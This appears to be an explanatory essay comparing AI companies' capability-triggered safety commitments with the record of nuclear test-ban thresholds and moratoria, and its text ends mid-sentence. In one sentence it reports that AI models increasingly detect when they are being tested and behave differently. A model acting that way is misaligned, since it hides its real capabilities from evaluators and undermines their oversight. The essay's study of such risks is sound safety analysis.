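# Commitments that expire or tighten when capabilities cross thresholds: the arms control record and AI safety

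## What is a capability-triggered commitment, and how can one fail?

A capability-triggered commitment is a promise whose duties begin, tighten, loosen or end when a technology reaches a stated capability. A state might agree to admit inspectors once its reactors can produce a certain amount of plutonium. A company might agree to restrict an AI model once the model can guide an amateur through making a poison. Such commitments are attractive because the burdensome duties come later, and only if they prove necessary. The delay is also a weakness, because the party that will have to bear the burden is often the one best placed to argue that the technology has not yet reached the stated capability.

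States have long written such promises into arms control, the practice by which rival states agree to limit the number, type, testing, spread or use of weapons. Most arms control relies on verification, which means checking whether a party is keeping its commitments. States do this with satellites, seismometers, data exchanges and inspections, although an inspection that reassures a rival may also show it something secret. Some agreements are flat bans. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines rest on the claim that certain risks are intolerable at any level. A triggered commitment instead permits an activity up to a threshold and attaches consequences to crossing it.

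AI companies began to make similar promises in 2023 about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given time. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking levels of model capability to required safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which the company would halt development.

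### The parts of a commitment

Every such commitment starts from a capability of concern, the ability that people fear. This is usually hard to observe, so drafters choose a proxy, a quantity that officials can measure instead. Explosive yield, for example, can serve as a proxy for a warhead's military value. For AI, lawmakers have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order of 2023 set a reporting duty at 10<sup>26</sup>, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. A proxy fails when it no longer tracks the capability it represents. If engineers learn to get the same ability from less compute, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. If computing gets cheap enough, the threshold starts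 to cover models that nobody is worried about.

The threshold is the level of capability that triggers the commitment, and it can be a number or a description. Numbers are easy to check but may be arbitrary. Descriptions stay closer to what people fear, but they leave more room to dispute whether the threshold has been crossed. AI companies mostly use descriptions, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls their thresholds largely qualitative.

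Somebody then has to take the measurement, and somebody has to declare that the threshold has been crossed. A commitment can fail at the second step even if the first succeeds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes an earlier version of the policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Staff tested the model and wrote a report, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final determination. If they decided to proceed, they informed the board. The people who declared the result therefore worked for the company that would bear its consequences.

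The next part is the consequence, which may be a lower ceiling, a new safeguard, a pause, or release from a duty. If nobody can carry it out when it falls due, those bound by the commitment have a reason to distort every earlier part, since the easiest way to avoid an impossible duty is to find that the trigger has not fired.

Most commitments also contain a way out. An escape clause lets a party leave or loosen the commitment in stated circumstances. An expiry clause ends it on a set date or after a stated event unless the parties renew it. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found escape clauses in 19 percent of a sample of international agreements and withdrawal provisions in 70 percent. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had no escape clause, no withdrawal provision and no limit on their duration. The chapter is part of a larger study, *The Continent of International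 Law*, in which the typical agreement has a limited duration.

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares these clauses to insurance policies. They persuade cautious states to join, and they make deeper promises possible because a state that has misjudged the future can adjust its duties instead of breaking them. But when exit is easy, a party may leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and its partners, expecting this, put less effort into complying. States may also refuse to sign an agreement that is too hard to leave, or sign it and then cheat when compliance becomes more burdensome. Security agreements appear to be stricter about exit than most. In an earlier sample of 142 treaties that Helfer cites, 60 percent had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none.

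### Four kinds of trigger

The trigger for changing a duty can be the power of the restrained party's own technology, a rival's capability, the ability to verify, or a date. Each of the four can change a duty in any direction, as these invented examples show.

| Trigger | The duty tightens | The duty loosens | The duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party's own capability | A company adds safeguards once its model can assist with weapons | A laboratory tests less often after its model falls far short of the threshold | A ban on using a system lapses once its owner can make it safe |
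| A rival's capability | Allies restrict exports further once a rival can copy the product | A ceiling on warship size rises after a rival builds above it | A party may withdraw once an outsider is close to overtaking it |
| The ability to verify | A limit on tests drops as instruments detect smaller ones | Inspectors visit less often once satellites can do their work | A blanket ban gives way once inspectors can tell civilian from military use |
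| A date | A cap falls every January | A restriction eases after five years | The treaty expires unless the parties renew it |

The warship example is an escalator clause, a type of escape clause that raises a limit by a set procedure when a rival exceeds it. Unlike withdrawal, it leaves some limit in place.

Each kind of trigger has a different weakness. When the trigger is a party's own capability, that party knows the capability best but also has the most reason to understate it. When it is a rival's capability, the party has reason to exaggerate, because doing so can justify release from the commitment. A trigger based on the ability to verify depends on scientific judgment, and experts who dislike the underlying policy can always ask for better instruments. A date is the most reliable trigger because it requires no judgment, but it also reflects the least information, since it arrives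 whether or not the danger has changed.

### If-then commitments and tripwires

The current vocabulary for such commitments in AI owes most to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2024 was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. His primer for Carnegie set out the "if-then commitment", under which a developer must have a matching set of safeguards Y in place by the time a model can do some dangerous thing X. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays deployment or development until they are. Karnofsky credited the phrase to an earlier paper, and the idea had already appeared in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which he had helped to develop. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and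 OpenAI.

The "X" in the formula is a tripwire capability: an ability that could pose serious catastrophic risk and would therefore call for strong, possibly costly, safeguards. Karnofsky proposed five tests for choosing one:

- A plausible account must connect the ability to harm.
- The safeguards must be hard to build, since a cheap fix needs no conditional promise and a company can simply apply it now.
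- The damage without them must be very high. His guide was a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in losses, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion.
- The wording must be exact enough to guide the design of a test.
- The ability might emerge fairly soon.

This produced six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for novices and one for state programmes. Two concern cyberattacks, one concerns mass persuasion, and one concerns the automation of AI research.

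The main political argument for if-then commitments is that people who disagree about when danger will come can still agree on a condition. Someone who expects the capability next year signs because the safeguards will arrive soon, while a sceptic who expects it in fifty years, or never, signs because the promise will require little beyond some testing. Let *p* be the chance, in one person's view, that the capability arrives while the commitment is in force, *B* the harm that the safeguards would then prevent, *C* their cost, and *t* the cost of testing in the meantime. The commitment is worth *p*(*B* − *C*) − *t* to that person. If *B* − *C* is 100 and *t* is 1, it is worth 89 to a person who puts *p* at 0.9 and 4 to a person who puts it at 0.05. Both should sign, and they can do so without agreeing on *p*, as long as they agree that *B* exceeds *C*.

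How much this achieves depends on what the sceptic has accepted. Someone who signs because *p* looks tiny has had little reason to think hard about the cost, *C*. When the capability arrives, *p* becomes 1 and the dispute about cost, which the condition had postponed, begins. METR also made the argument only on the condition that evaluations are accurate enough, and conceded that the science was very new. Those most worried about AI object that no test can fully rule out a dangerous ability, so the framework may never be cautious enough for someone who thinks the risk is huge and imminent. The Carnegie Endowment primer grants this objection.

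Experience has since weakened the assumption that everyone would see when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported that pre-set capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough for governments to take the alarm seriously.

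### One tripwire taken apart

The worked example in the Carnegie Endowment primer concerns weapons of mass destruction. The dangerous capability is acting as an expert adviser who can guide a malicious amateur, step by step, to produce and release a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky gave illustrative figures for the threshold. The amateur has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses the threshold if it gives such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. Karnofsky did not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

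The decisive test would be to give amateurs the model and see whether they build a weapon, but nobody can do that, so researchers need proxies. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen. A cheaper option is for a human expert to play the part of the model over a messaging service, which would show researchers where advice helps most and give them transcripts to turn into automated questions. The cheapest proxy, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is a written test of chemistry and biology.

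These simple tests can show that a model is far from the tripwire, but not that it has reached it. A model that could guide an amateur to a weapon would surely pass a biology quiz, so failing the quiz is good evidence that the model is far from having that ability. Passing shows very little, because a model can pass a quiz without being able to help anyone build a weapon. As models improve, they pass all the easy tests, and the results no longer help developers judge how close a model is to the tripwire. Karnofsky's answer was the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous ability, but no practical test would remain to show that, so the developer should act as though the model had crossed the tripwire.

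A commitment can also fail because of timing, since a model can cross a threshold between two tests. Anthropic's first policy, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes, addressed this by testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the resources put into training) and triggering a warning before the threshold, with a safety buffer meant to equal a sixfold increase.

In the example, once a model crosses the threshold, the developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can strip out the model's safeguards. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, which probably means pausing development when warning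 signs appear.

The example is least detailed about who measures capabilities and who declares that a threshold has been crossed. Karnofsky wrote it for "a company or regulator", described outside testers and auditors as desirable, and expected that voluntary promises alone would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

It has an optional escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if an actor outside the system is close to building more capable models. A rival's capability can thus release the developer from a promise that its own capability triggered. METR's version was narrower. The developer first had to exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, and then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its work was no longer safe. The example has no expiry clause. A company hardly needs one, since it can rewrite its own policy without asking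 anyone, whereas a state that wants different treaty terms has to persuade the other parties or withdraw.

### Four outcomes

A commitment of this kind can have one of four outcomes. It *held* if the trigger fired, or events tested the limit, and the parties did what the text required. It *eroded* if the restraint weakened because the parties moved, redefined or ignored the threshold, or declared it unmet. It *outlived its condition* if the restraint continued after the text stopped requiring it, as when a state keeps up a moratorium (a declared pause in an activity, usually without a treaty) after the event that was supposed to end it. It *never operated* if the trigger did not fire and nothing tested the limit.

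These verdicts concern the condition and its wording, and they can differ from a verdict on safety. A treaty that lapses on its stated date has worked as written, even if the world is more dangerous afterward. A change of threshold is not always erosion, since replacing a bad proxy with a better one may leave the restraint as strong as before, or stronger. The test is to compare what the parties had to do before and after the change. Different clauses of one agreement can also earn different verdicts.

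Commitments that never operated are the easiest to misread. Their inactivity is usually weak evidence of whether they would work, though supporters can call it a success and critics can call the clause hollow. Suppose a sound clause would fire 95 percent of the time if the capability arrived, and a hollow one 20 percent of the time. If the capability had only a 5 percent chance of arriving, the sound clause would stay inactive with a probability of about 95 percent and the hollow one with a probability of 99 percent. An observer who began with even odds between the two should then put the chance that the clause is sound at 49 percent, almost unchanged. If the capability had certainly arrived and the clause still had not fired, that chance would fall from 50 percent to about 6 percent.

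To judge a trigger that has not fired, we need to know whether the capability arrived, and often nobody does. The commitment may have deterred the party from crossing the threshold, which would be a success but would look the same as having no effect. Or the party may have crossed the threshold without the measurement detecting it. This second possibility is a practical concern for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

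## Did nuclear test limits tighten as detection improved?

In February 1960 the United States proposed a limit on underground nuclear tests that would fall as scientists learned to detect smaller explosions. The trigger was to be the ability to verify. Detection turned out far better than leading American advisers had predicted, but no treaty ever contained the clause. In 1974 the superpowers settled on a limit of 150 kilotons, and it never moved. (A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15.)

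### The 1958 estimate

Fallout from tests in the atmosphere had alarmed the public, and by the mid-1950s both superpowers saw a need to discuss a ban. Monitors could readily detect explosions in the air or the sea, but underground explosions were harder to detect. If the debris stays buried, distant instruments pick up only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. When Western and Soviet scientists opened the Conference of Experts in Geneva on 1 July 1958, they had data from a single contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada.

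*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the delegates argued about the number of monitoring posts a ban would need. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events as small as one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, offered a compromise of 160 to 170 posts, which he believed could identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events, which the Soviets estimated at about 20 a year and the Americans at about 100.

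The conference recommended a system based on Penney's. It did not settle whether every suspicious event would lead to an inspection or whether each government could veto one. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* observed that politics influenced the technical talks throughout and that several technical agreements reflected Soviet political concessions.

The estimate lasted less than five months. In January 1959 the American delegation reported, based on new underground tests in Nevada, that Penney's system would reach its 90 percent standard only at about 20 kilotons. Only two of the eight new explosions had produced enough seismic data to judge the system. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the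 true number was about zero.

A second setback came from a calculation by Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation. He found that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would not permanently deform the surrounding rock, and that this could shrink its seismic signal by a factor of as much as 300. When the Americans presented this technique, called decoupling, in Geneva, the Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade one. The threat was real but smaller than Latter's figure suggested. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, put the reduction at a factor of about 70 for low-frequency waves and between 7 and 10 for high-frequency ones. It also concluded that nobody could secretly build a cavity big enough to hide a ten-kiloton explosion.

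### A limit designed to fall

The United States responded to these doubts by planning to ban only the tests that monitors could police and to extend the ban later. A draft instruction of January 1960, in the U.S. State Department's *Tabs A and B to Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals*, described a phased treaty that would prohibit underground explosions above seismic magnitude 4.75. Magnitude measures the size of a seismic wave on a logarithmic scale, so each extra unit means a wave ten times as large. The treaty was to provide for lowering the threshold as a joint research programme improved the monitoring system.

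Because the limit was written as a magnitude, monitors could compare a reading with it directly, without first agreeing how many kilotons the reading represented. But the draft didn't specify how much detection had to improve before the limit was lowered, how far it would be lowered, or who would decide. The drafters also disagreed about whether the threshold should eventually be eliminated. The text included the phrase "lowering [or eliminating]", and the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, wanted "or eliminating" removed. The draft also ruled out any moratorium on tests below the threshold, so that the United States could go on testing small weapons.

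American negotiators presented the plan on 11 February 1960, with a quota of about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, at first held out for a complete ban. On 19 March he accepted the 4.75 limit and the joint research, but he insisted on a moratorium on tests below that limit and offered no inspection quota. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then proposed their own moratorium on small tests. Tsarapkin called this "a very encouraging step forward", according to Papers Past's *Bomb Ban Proposal “Very Encouraging”*, a newspaper report from Geneva. The remaining disagreement was over how long the moratorium would last. The Soviet Union wanted four or five years, which the Americans thought excessive.

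The next dispute was over the research programme. Studying the seismic signals of nuclear explosions required setting some off, and the Soviet government suspected that some of these would double as weapons tests. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* lists the Soviet objections: too many nuclear shots, an unnecessary study of decoupling, and too few safeguards over the devices. The suspicion had some basis, since Richards and Zavales report that the US Defense Department planned to attach weapons-effects studies to the seismic experiments. The dispute also endangered the moratorium, which the Americans had made conditional on joint research.

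The two sides also could not agree on inspections. In 1961 the United States still wanted 20 a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. On 28 August the American delegate proposed dropping the 4.75 threshold, which would have made the ban complete, in return for more inspections or monitoring posts. The Soviet government refused, and three days later it ended the testing moratorium that had begun in 1958. The conference closed in January 1962 without a joint statement.

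### The treaty that left underground tests out

Improvements in detection changed the American position after that. The United States had begun to spend heavily on seismology, and a new network that grew to about 125 standard stations supplied better data. American scientists cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to 40. The United States dropped the 4.75 threshold in favour of a complete ban and reduced its demand for inspections to between eight and ten a year. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept two or three. The two sides did not close the gap, and President Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a complete ban even if they did.

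The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal at any yield, as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. The treaty had no verification provisions, because each side could monitor the three banned environments from outside the other's territory. In the preamble, the parties declared themselves "determined to continue negotiations" towards ending all tests (National Archives).

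The terms of American ratification worked against tighter limits on testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the treaty on four conditions, including an extensive programme of underground testing, and Kennedy accepted them. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

Meanwhile seismologists solved much of the problem that had blocked a wider ban. They found that when an explosion and an earthquake send equally strong waves through the deep Earth, the explosion produces much weaker surface waves. Comparing the two kinds of wave therefore separates most explosions from earthquakes. The method came too late for the 1963 talks. By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built Penney's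 network. Apart from a brief effort in the late 1970s, governments did not negotiate verification of a complete ban again until 1994.

### Why 150 kilotons?

The next limit came out of summit diplomacy. In March 1974 the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to seek a ban on tests above some yield, and delegations met in Moscow to write a treaty in time for President Nixon's visit that summer. They finished the text within weeks but left the yield limit blank.

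Both militaries wanted a high threshold. Roland Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, recalled that the Soviet defence ministries proposed a sliding scale with one or two explosions a year above a megaton (1,000 kilotons) and three or four of 500 kilotons. Timerbaev (2007) reports in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that a former deputy to Henry Kissinger told him the American military asked for 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought this too high and agreed on 200 with his Soviet counterpart. At the summit Nixon proposed 150, and Brezhnev accepted over his own foreign minister's objection. Timerbaev was not present, but he considered the story fairly reliable.

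Detection had little to do with these numbers, since seismologists could already recognise explosions far smaller than 150 kilotons. It mattered more that both countries had essentially finished developing their largest warheads, so a limit at this level restricted them little, and that both leaders wanted an agreement to support détente. Edward Ifft, the deputy head of the American delegation, adds in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that large tests in Nevada were shaking buildings in Las Vegas.

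The 150-kiloton limit was still a real constraint. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976, three of them between 1.5 and 10 megatons. He also counts at least 13 American tests above 150 kilotons, although that total includes a very large test from 1971. The parties left time for such tests by delaying the start of the limit until 31 March 1976.

The parties to the treaty also undertook to keep underground tests to a minimum and to continue negotiating towards ending them all, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a page from PNND, a network of legislators who favour nuclear disarmament. But they did not set a date or a lower limit, or specify a finding about detection that would require another step. The treaty did not include the 1960 idea of lowering the limit as research advanced.

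Civilian nuclear explosions were a loophole that needed a separate treaty. The Soviet Union was using them for engineering work, such as putting out gas-well fires and creating underground storage, and eventually carried out 124. A device for digging a canal works much like a bomb, so a weapons designer could have tested a bomb under a civilian label. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 therefore classified explosions by location instead of intent. Any explosion at a declared weapons test site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful. Single peaceful explosions had the same 150-kiloton limit as weapons tests. A group of explosions could total 1,500 kilotons, but observers from the other side could check that no single one exceeded 150.

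Neither treaty entered into force until 11 December 1990. Both governments observed the 150-kiloton limit from 1976 anyway, but without the exchange of geological data and known yields that the negotiators had designed to make it verifiable, because that exchange would begin only on ratification. The US Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted that American instruments could measure Soviet tests accurately, yet without ratification the United States did not receive data that might have improved those measurements. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the original protocol also gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other reported.

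### How a lawful test could look illegal

Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion from its magnitude with a formula of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub>(*Y*),

where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to explosions of known yield. The constants depend on the rock. Beneath Nevada the upper mantle is hot and absorbs much of the energy of a seismic wave. Beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, it is cold and solid, and waves pass through with little loss. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan.

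Richards and Zavales give coefficients that other seismologists later published for the two sites: *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81 for Nevada, and *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 for part of Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons there would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082. An analyst who applied the Nevada constants to that reading would get (6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.669 as the logarithm of the yield. That corresponds to about 467 kilotons, about three times the actual yield of this lawful test.

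| | Nevada formula | Semipalatinsk formula |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test | 5.68 | 6.08 |
| Yield inferred from magnitude 6.082 | about 467 kilotons | 150 kilotons |
| Yield inferred from magnitude 4.75 | about 11 kilotons | about 2.5 kilotons |

The last row shows the limit proposed in 1960, magnitude 4.75, which American experts then believed corresponded to about 20 kilotons. By the later formulas, it would have held the United States to about 11 kilotons in Nevada and the Soviet Union to about 2.5 at Semipalatinsk. A limit set in kilotons avoids this inequality on paper, but it is harder to check than a magnitude limit because the parties can dispute how to convert magnitude to yield. By these figures, the 1974 limit was about 14 times looser than the 1960 proposal in Nevada and 60 times looser at Semipalatinsk.

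American officials subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes before applying the Nevada formula, but government panels of seismologists repeatedly found the correction too small, and the government raised it several times. With the constants above, a correction of 0.2 would make the 150-kiloton test look like 264 kilotons, and a correction of 0.35 would make it look like 173. British seismologists, who accounted better for the geology, produced lower estimates. Ifft describes years of "yield wars" before American officials accepted that the British figures were more accurate.

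Newspapers began reporting accusations of Soviet cheating soon after the treaty was signed, and in 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The Office of Technology Assessment found that the seismic data did not support this. Because yield estimates vary around the true value, some would exceed the 150-kiloton limit even if every test were legal. Some methods gave central estimates above the limit for about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests, and for roughly as many American tests. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist who had advised the American delegation in 1974, and his colleagues calculated that the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 averaged 150 kilotons.

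The accusers also cited, as evidence that the Soviet Union had first respected the limit and then abandoned it, a noticeable increase in the size of the largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan about two years after the treaty. But Soviet testers may have moved their larger explosions there from an Arctic site. Ifft writes that he still does not know whether either country ever exceeded 150 kilotons. The negotiators had expected accidents and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

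### What monitors could do by 1988

The Office of Technology Assessment asked how low a limit the United States could verify, assuming that the Soviet Union tried hard to cheat. Its answer depended on the yield:

- Above 10 kilotons, monitors could rely on stations outside the Soviet Union, and no method of evasion was credible.
- From 10 kilotons down to 1 or 2, they would need stations inside the country and treaty rules on large chemical explosions, which a cheat could use as cover. Most experts thought that a good network could police a limit of about 5 kilotons.
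- Below 1 or 2 kilotons, instruments might detect a muffled test but could not confidently tell it from a small earthquake or a mining blast.
- A complete ban would always leave some yield too small to monitor. Whether to accept one was a political judgment about how much such tests mattered.

The study then sketched a treaty much like the 1960 proposal. The parties would begin with a limit of 10 kilotons and build a network designed to monitor tests down to 1 or 2 kilotons. They would also calibrate the test sites with explosions of known yield. After the network had run for some years, they would review the results and lower the limit to whatever it had proved able to verify. The office presented this as the most that seismology could support and acknowledged that governments might prefer a higher or lower limit for other reasons.

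The Reagan administration concentrated instead on measuring large tests more precisely. It favoured CORRTEX, a technique that uses a cable in a hole drilled about ten metres from the shaft holding the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, shortening the electrical circuit. Instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens, and engineers calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

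In 1988 each side tried the method at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both governments were satisfied and wrote new protocols for the 1974 and 1976 treaties. The protocols allowed such measurements for any test above 50 kilotons, on-site inspection above 35 kilotons, and the use of seismic stations in the host country. Both countries ratified the treaties in 1990.

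CORRTEX had a claimed accuracy of a factor of 1.3, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield would lie between the estimate divided by 1.3 and the estimate multiplied by 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that ordinary seismology could be just as accurate once the Soviet site had been calibrated. Unlike CORRTEX, seismic stations could also help to detect secret tests and verify a much lower limit. The administration's choice of CORRTEX made the existing limit easier to verify but did almost nothing to prepare for a lower one.

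### Why the limit never moved

By 1985 an array of seismometers in Norway could record a Soviet explosion 3,800 kilometres away with a yield of a quarter of a kiloton, one six-hundredth of the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. Identifying an explosion that somebody is trying to hide is harder than recording one, but even the cautious 10-kiloton figure was only a fifteenth of the limit.

Doubts about verification explain the early failures better than the later ones. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device in New Mexico, and seismologists estimated its depth at 130 kilometres when it was actually about 350 metres. The inspection rules the Soviet Union had proposed would have classed it as an earthquake. Officials who hesitated after such results had good reason, and Soviet resistance to inspections made the problem worse.

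By the 1980s, the accuracy required to monitor the treaty was rising as instruments improved. In 1974, American officials had considered a factor of two adequate. Once CORRTEX offered a factor of 1.3, that became the requirement, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people suspected the administration had chosen the figure to suit the method. A factor of two was already accurate enough to make large violations risky. At that accuracy, a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring at or below the 150-kiloton limit, and three such tests had about one chance in 64,000 of all doing so.

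Military demand for testing explains the limits better than improved detection does. It accounts for the Joint Chiefs' conditions in 1963 and the request for 600 kilotons in 1974. In 1986 the Reagan administration stated that some testing would remain necessary as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Better verification was only one of its conditions for a complete ban. The others, which better seismometers could not have met, included deep arms reductions and a better balance of conventional forces.

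Events after 1988 fit this account. Reagan had offered to negotiate further limits once the verification problems were solved, but the ceiling was still 150 kilotons when the treaty entered into force. The evidence is limited, because the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1991 and the United States in 1992, which left little time to negotiate a lower limit.

An automatic reduction might have helped slightly. With a scheduled review and a lower limit as the default, a government that wanted to stay at 150 kilotons would have had to argue for it instead of merely delaying. But a government that wanted to keep testing could have rejected such a clause in 1974, or accepted it and later denied that detection had improved enough. The dispute over accuracy shows how easy that denial would have been.

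The 150-kiloton limit held, as far as the seismic evidence can show, although it was not legally in force for most of its life. It ended the testing of very large warheads. It also made yield estimation a research priority, as *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River* (Ringdal and Marshall, 1989) describes, and eventually brought each side's scientists to the other's test site. The promise to keep negotiating did not hold as well, since Reagan cancelled the talks his predecessor had begun on a complete ban.

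Both countries had largely finished with the tests that the treaty prohibited, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that it neither reduced the number of tests nor prevented new types of warhead. Supporters can still fairly say that a high limit was better than none. Lowering the limit to what monitors could verify might not have achieved much more. A 1988 paper in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued that a 10-kiloton limit would have stopped little except the introduction of new high-yield secondaries, the second stages that give thermonuclear weapons most of their power.

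## Did pauses in nuclear testing last when their conditions lapsed?

The 150-kiloton treaty limited the size of nuclear tests, but nuclear powers have also paused testing altogether, usually on the condition that others do the same. The pause that began in 1958, the Soviet one of 1985 and the American one of 1992 all continued after events had released a party from its promise. The Soviet Union ended the 1958 pause with one day's notice. The American pause has now lasted 34 years, although on a plain reading the law behind it stopped requiring it in 1998.

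### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 22 August 1958, the day after the Conference of Experts closed in Geneva, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year once treaty talks began, unless the Soviet Union tested during that time. He would renew the pause a year at a time if an inspection system was working and arms control talks were making progress. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union had announced a halt in March but had dropped it by the autumn because the United States and Britain kept testing.

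The American condition lapsed within days. The talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union tested nuclear bombs on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower announced that these tests had freed the United States from its offer, but continued the pause. In August 1959 he extended it to the end of the year, and the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. On 29 December he declared the United States free to test from the new year, promising only to announce any resumption in advance. The country still did not test for another 20 months.

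It soon became arguable whether the Soviet promise still applied, too, because France, a Western power outside the talks, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. It is doubtful that a state testing for the first time was "resuming", but the French tests gave the Soviet government a pretext, which it did not use for a year and a half. On 31 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, it announced that it would test again, and it set off the first explosion the next day. More than 50 followed in about two months, including one of roughly 50 megatons, the largest ever. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July, while his diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The United States carried out a small underground test on 15 September but did not begin a new atmospheric series until April 1962.

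The parties had never agreed on what counted as a test. During the pause, scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, ran several dozen "hydronuclear" experiments, in which a brief chain reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. American officials did not regard these as weapons tests. Sixty years later, American officials accused Russia and China of breaking their own pauses with explosions that were also very small.

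### A pause that nobody joined

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, began a unilateral pause on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. It was to last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined, arguing that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and that American security required more testing.

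Gorbachev extended the pause anyway, and in March 1986 he said it would last until the next American test rather than a fixed date. The United States tested on 10 April, and the Soviet government declared itself free to resume. But the reactor at Chernobyl exploded two weeks later, and Gorbachev extended the pause to August and then to the end of the year. In December he announced that it would end with the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February and the Soviet Union on 26 February.

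When the trigger in the last version of the condition was met, the Soviet government did what it had said it would do. But the pause did not persuade the United States to stop testing. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the pause because it valued its own tests more than Soviet restraint.

### The law of 1992

The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990, and Gorbachev declared another moratorium a year later. France announced one in April 1992. Congress responded with the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment. In its *Statement of Administration Policy* on an earlier version, the White House had strongly objected to a one-year halt, calling underground tests essential to a credible deterrent. President George H. W. Bush nevertheless signed the final text on 2 October, a month before the presidential election. The amendment was one section of a spending act that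 also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state.

In *Public Law 102-377* (1992), the U.S. Congress set out three stages:

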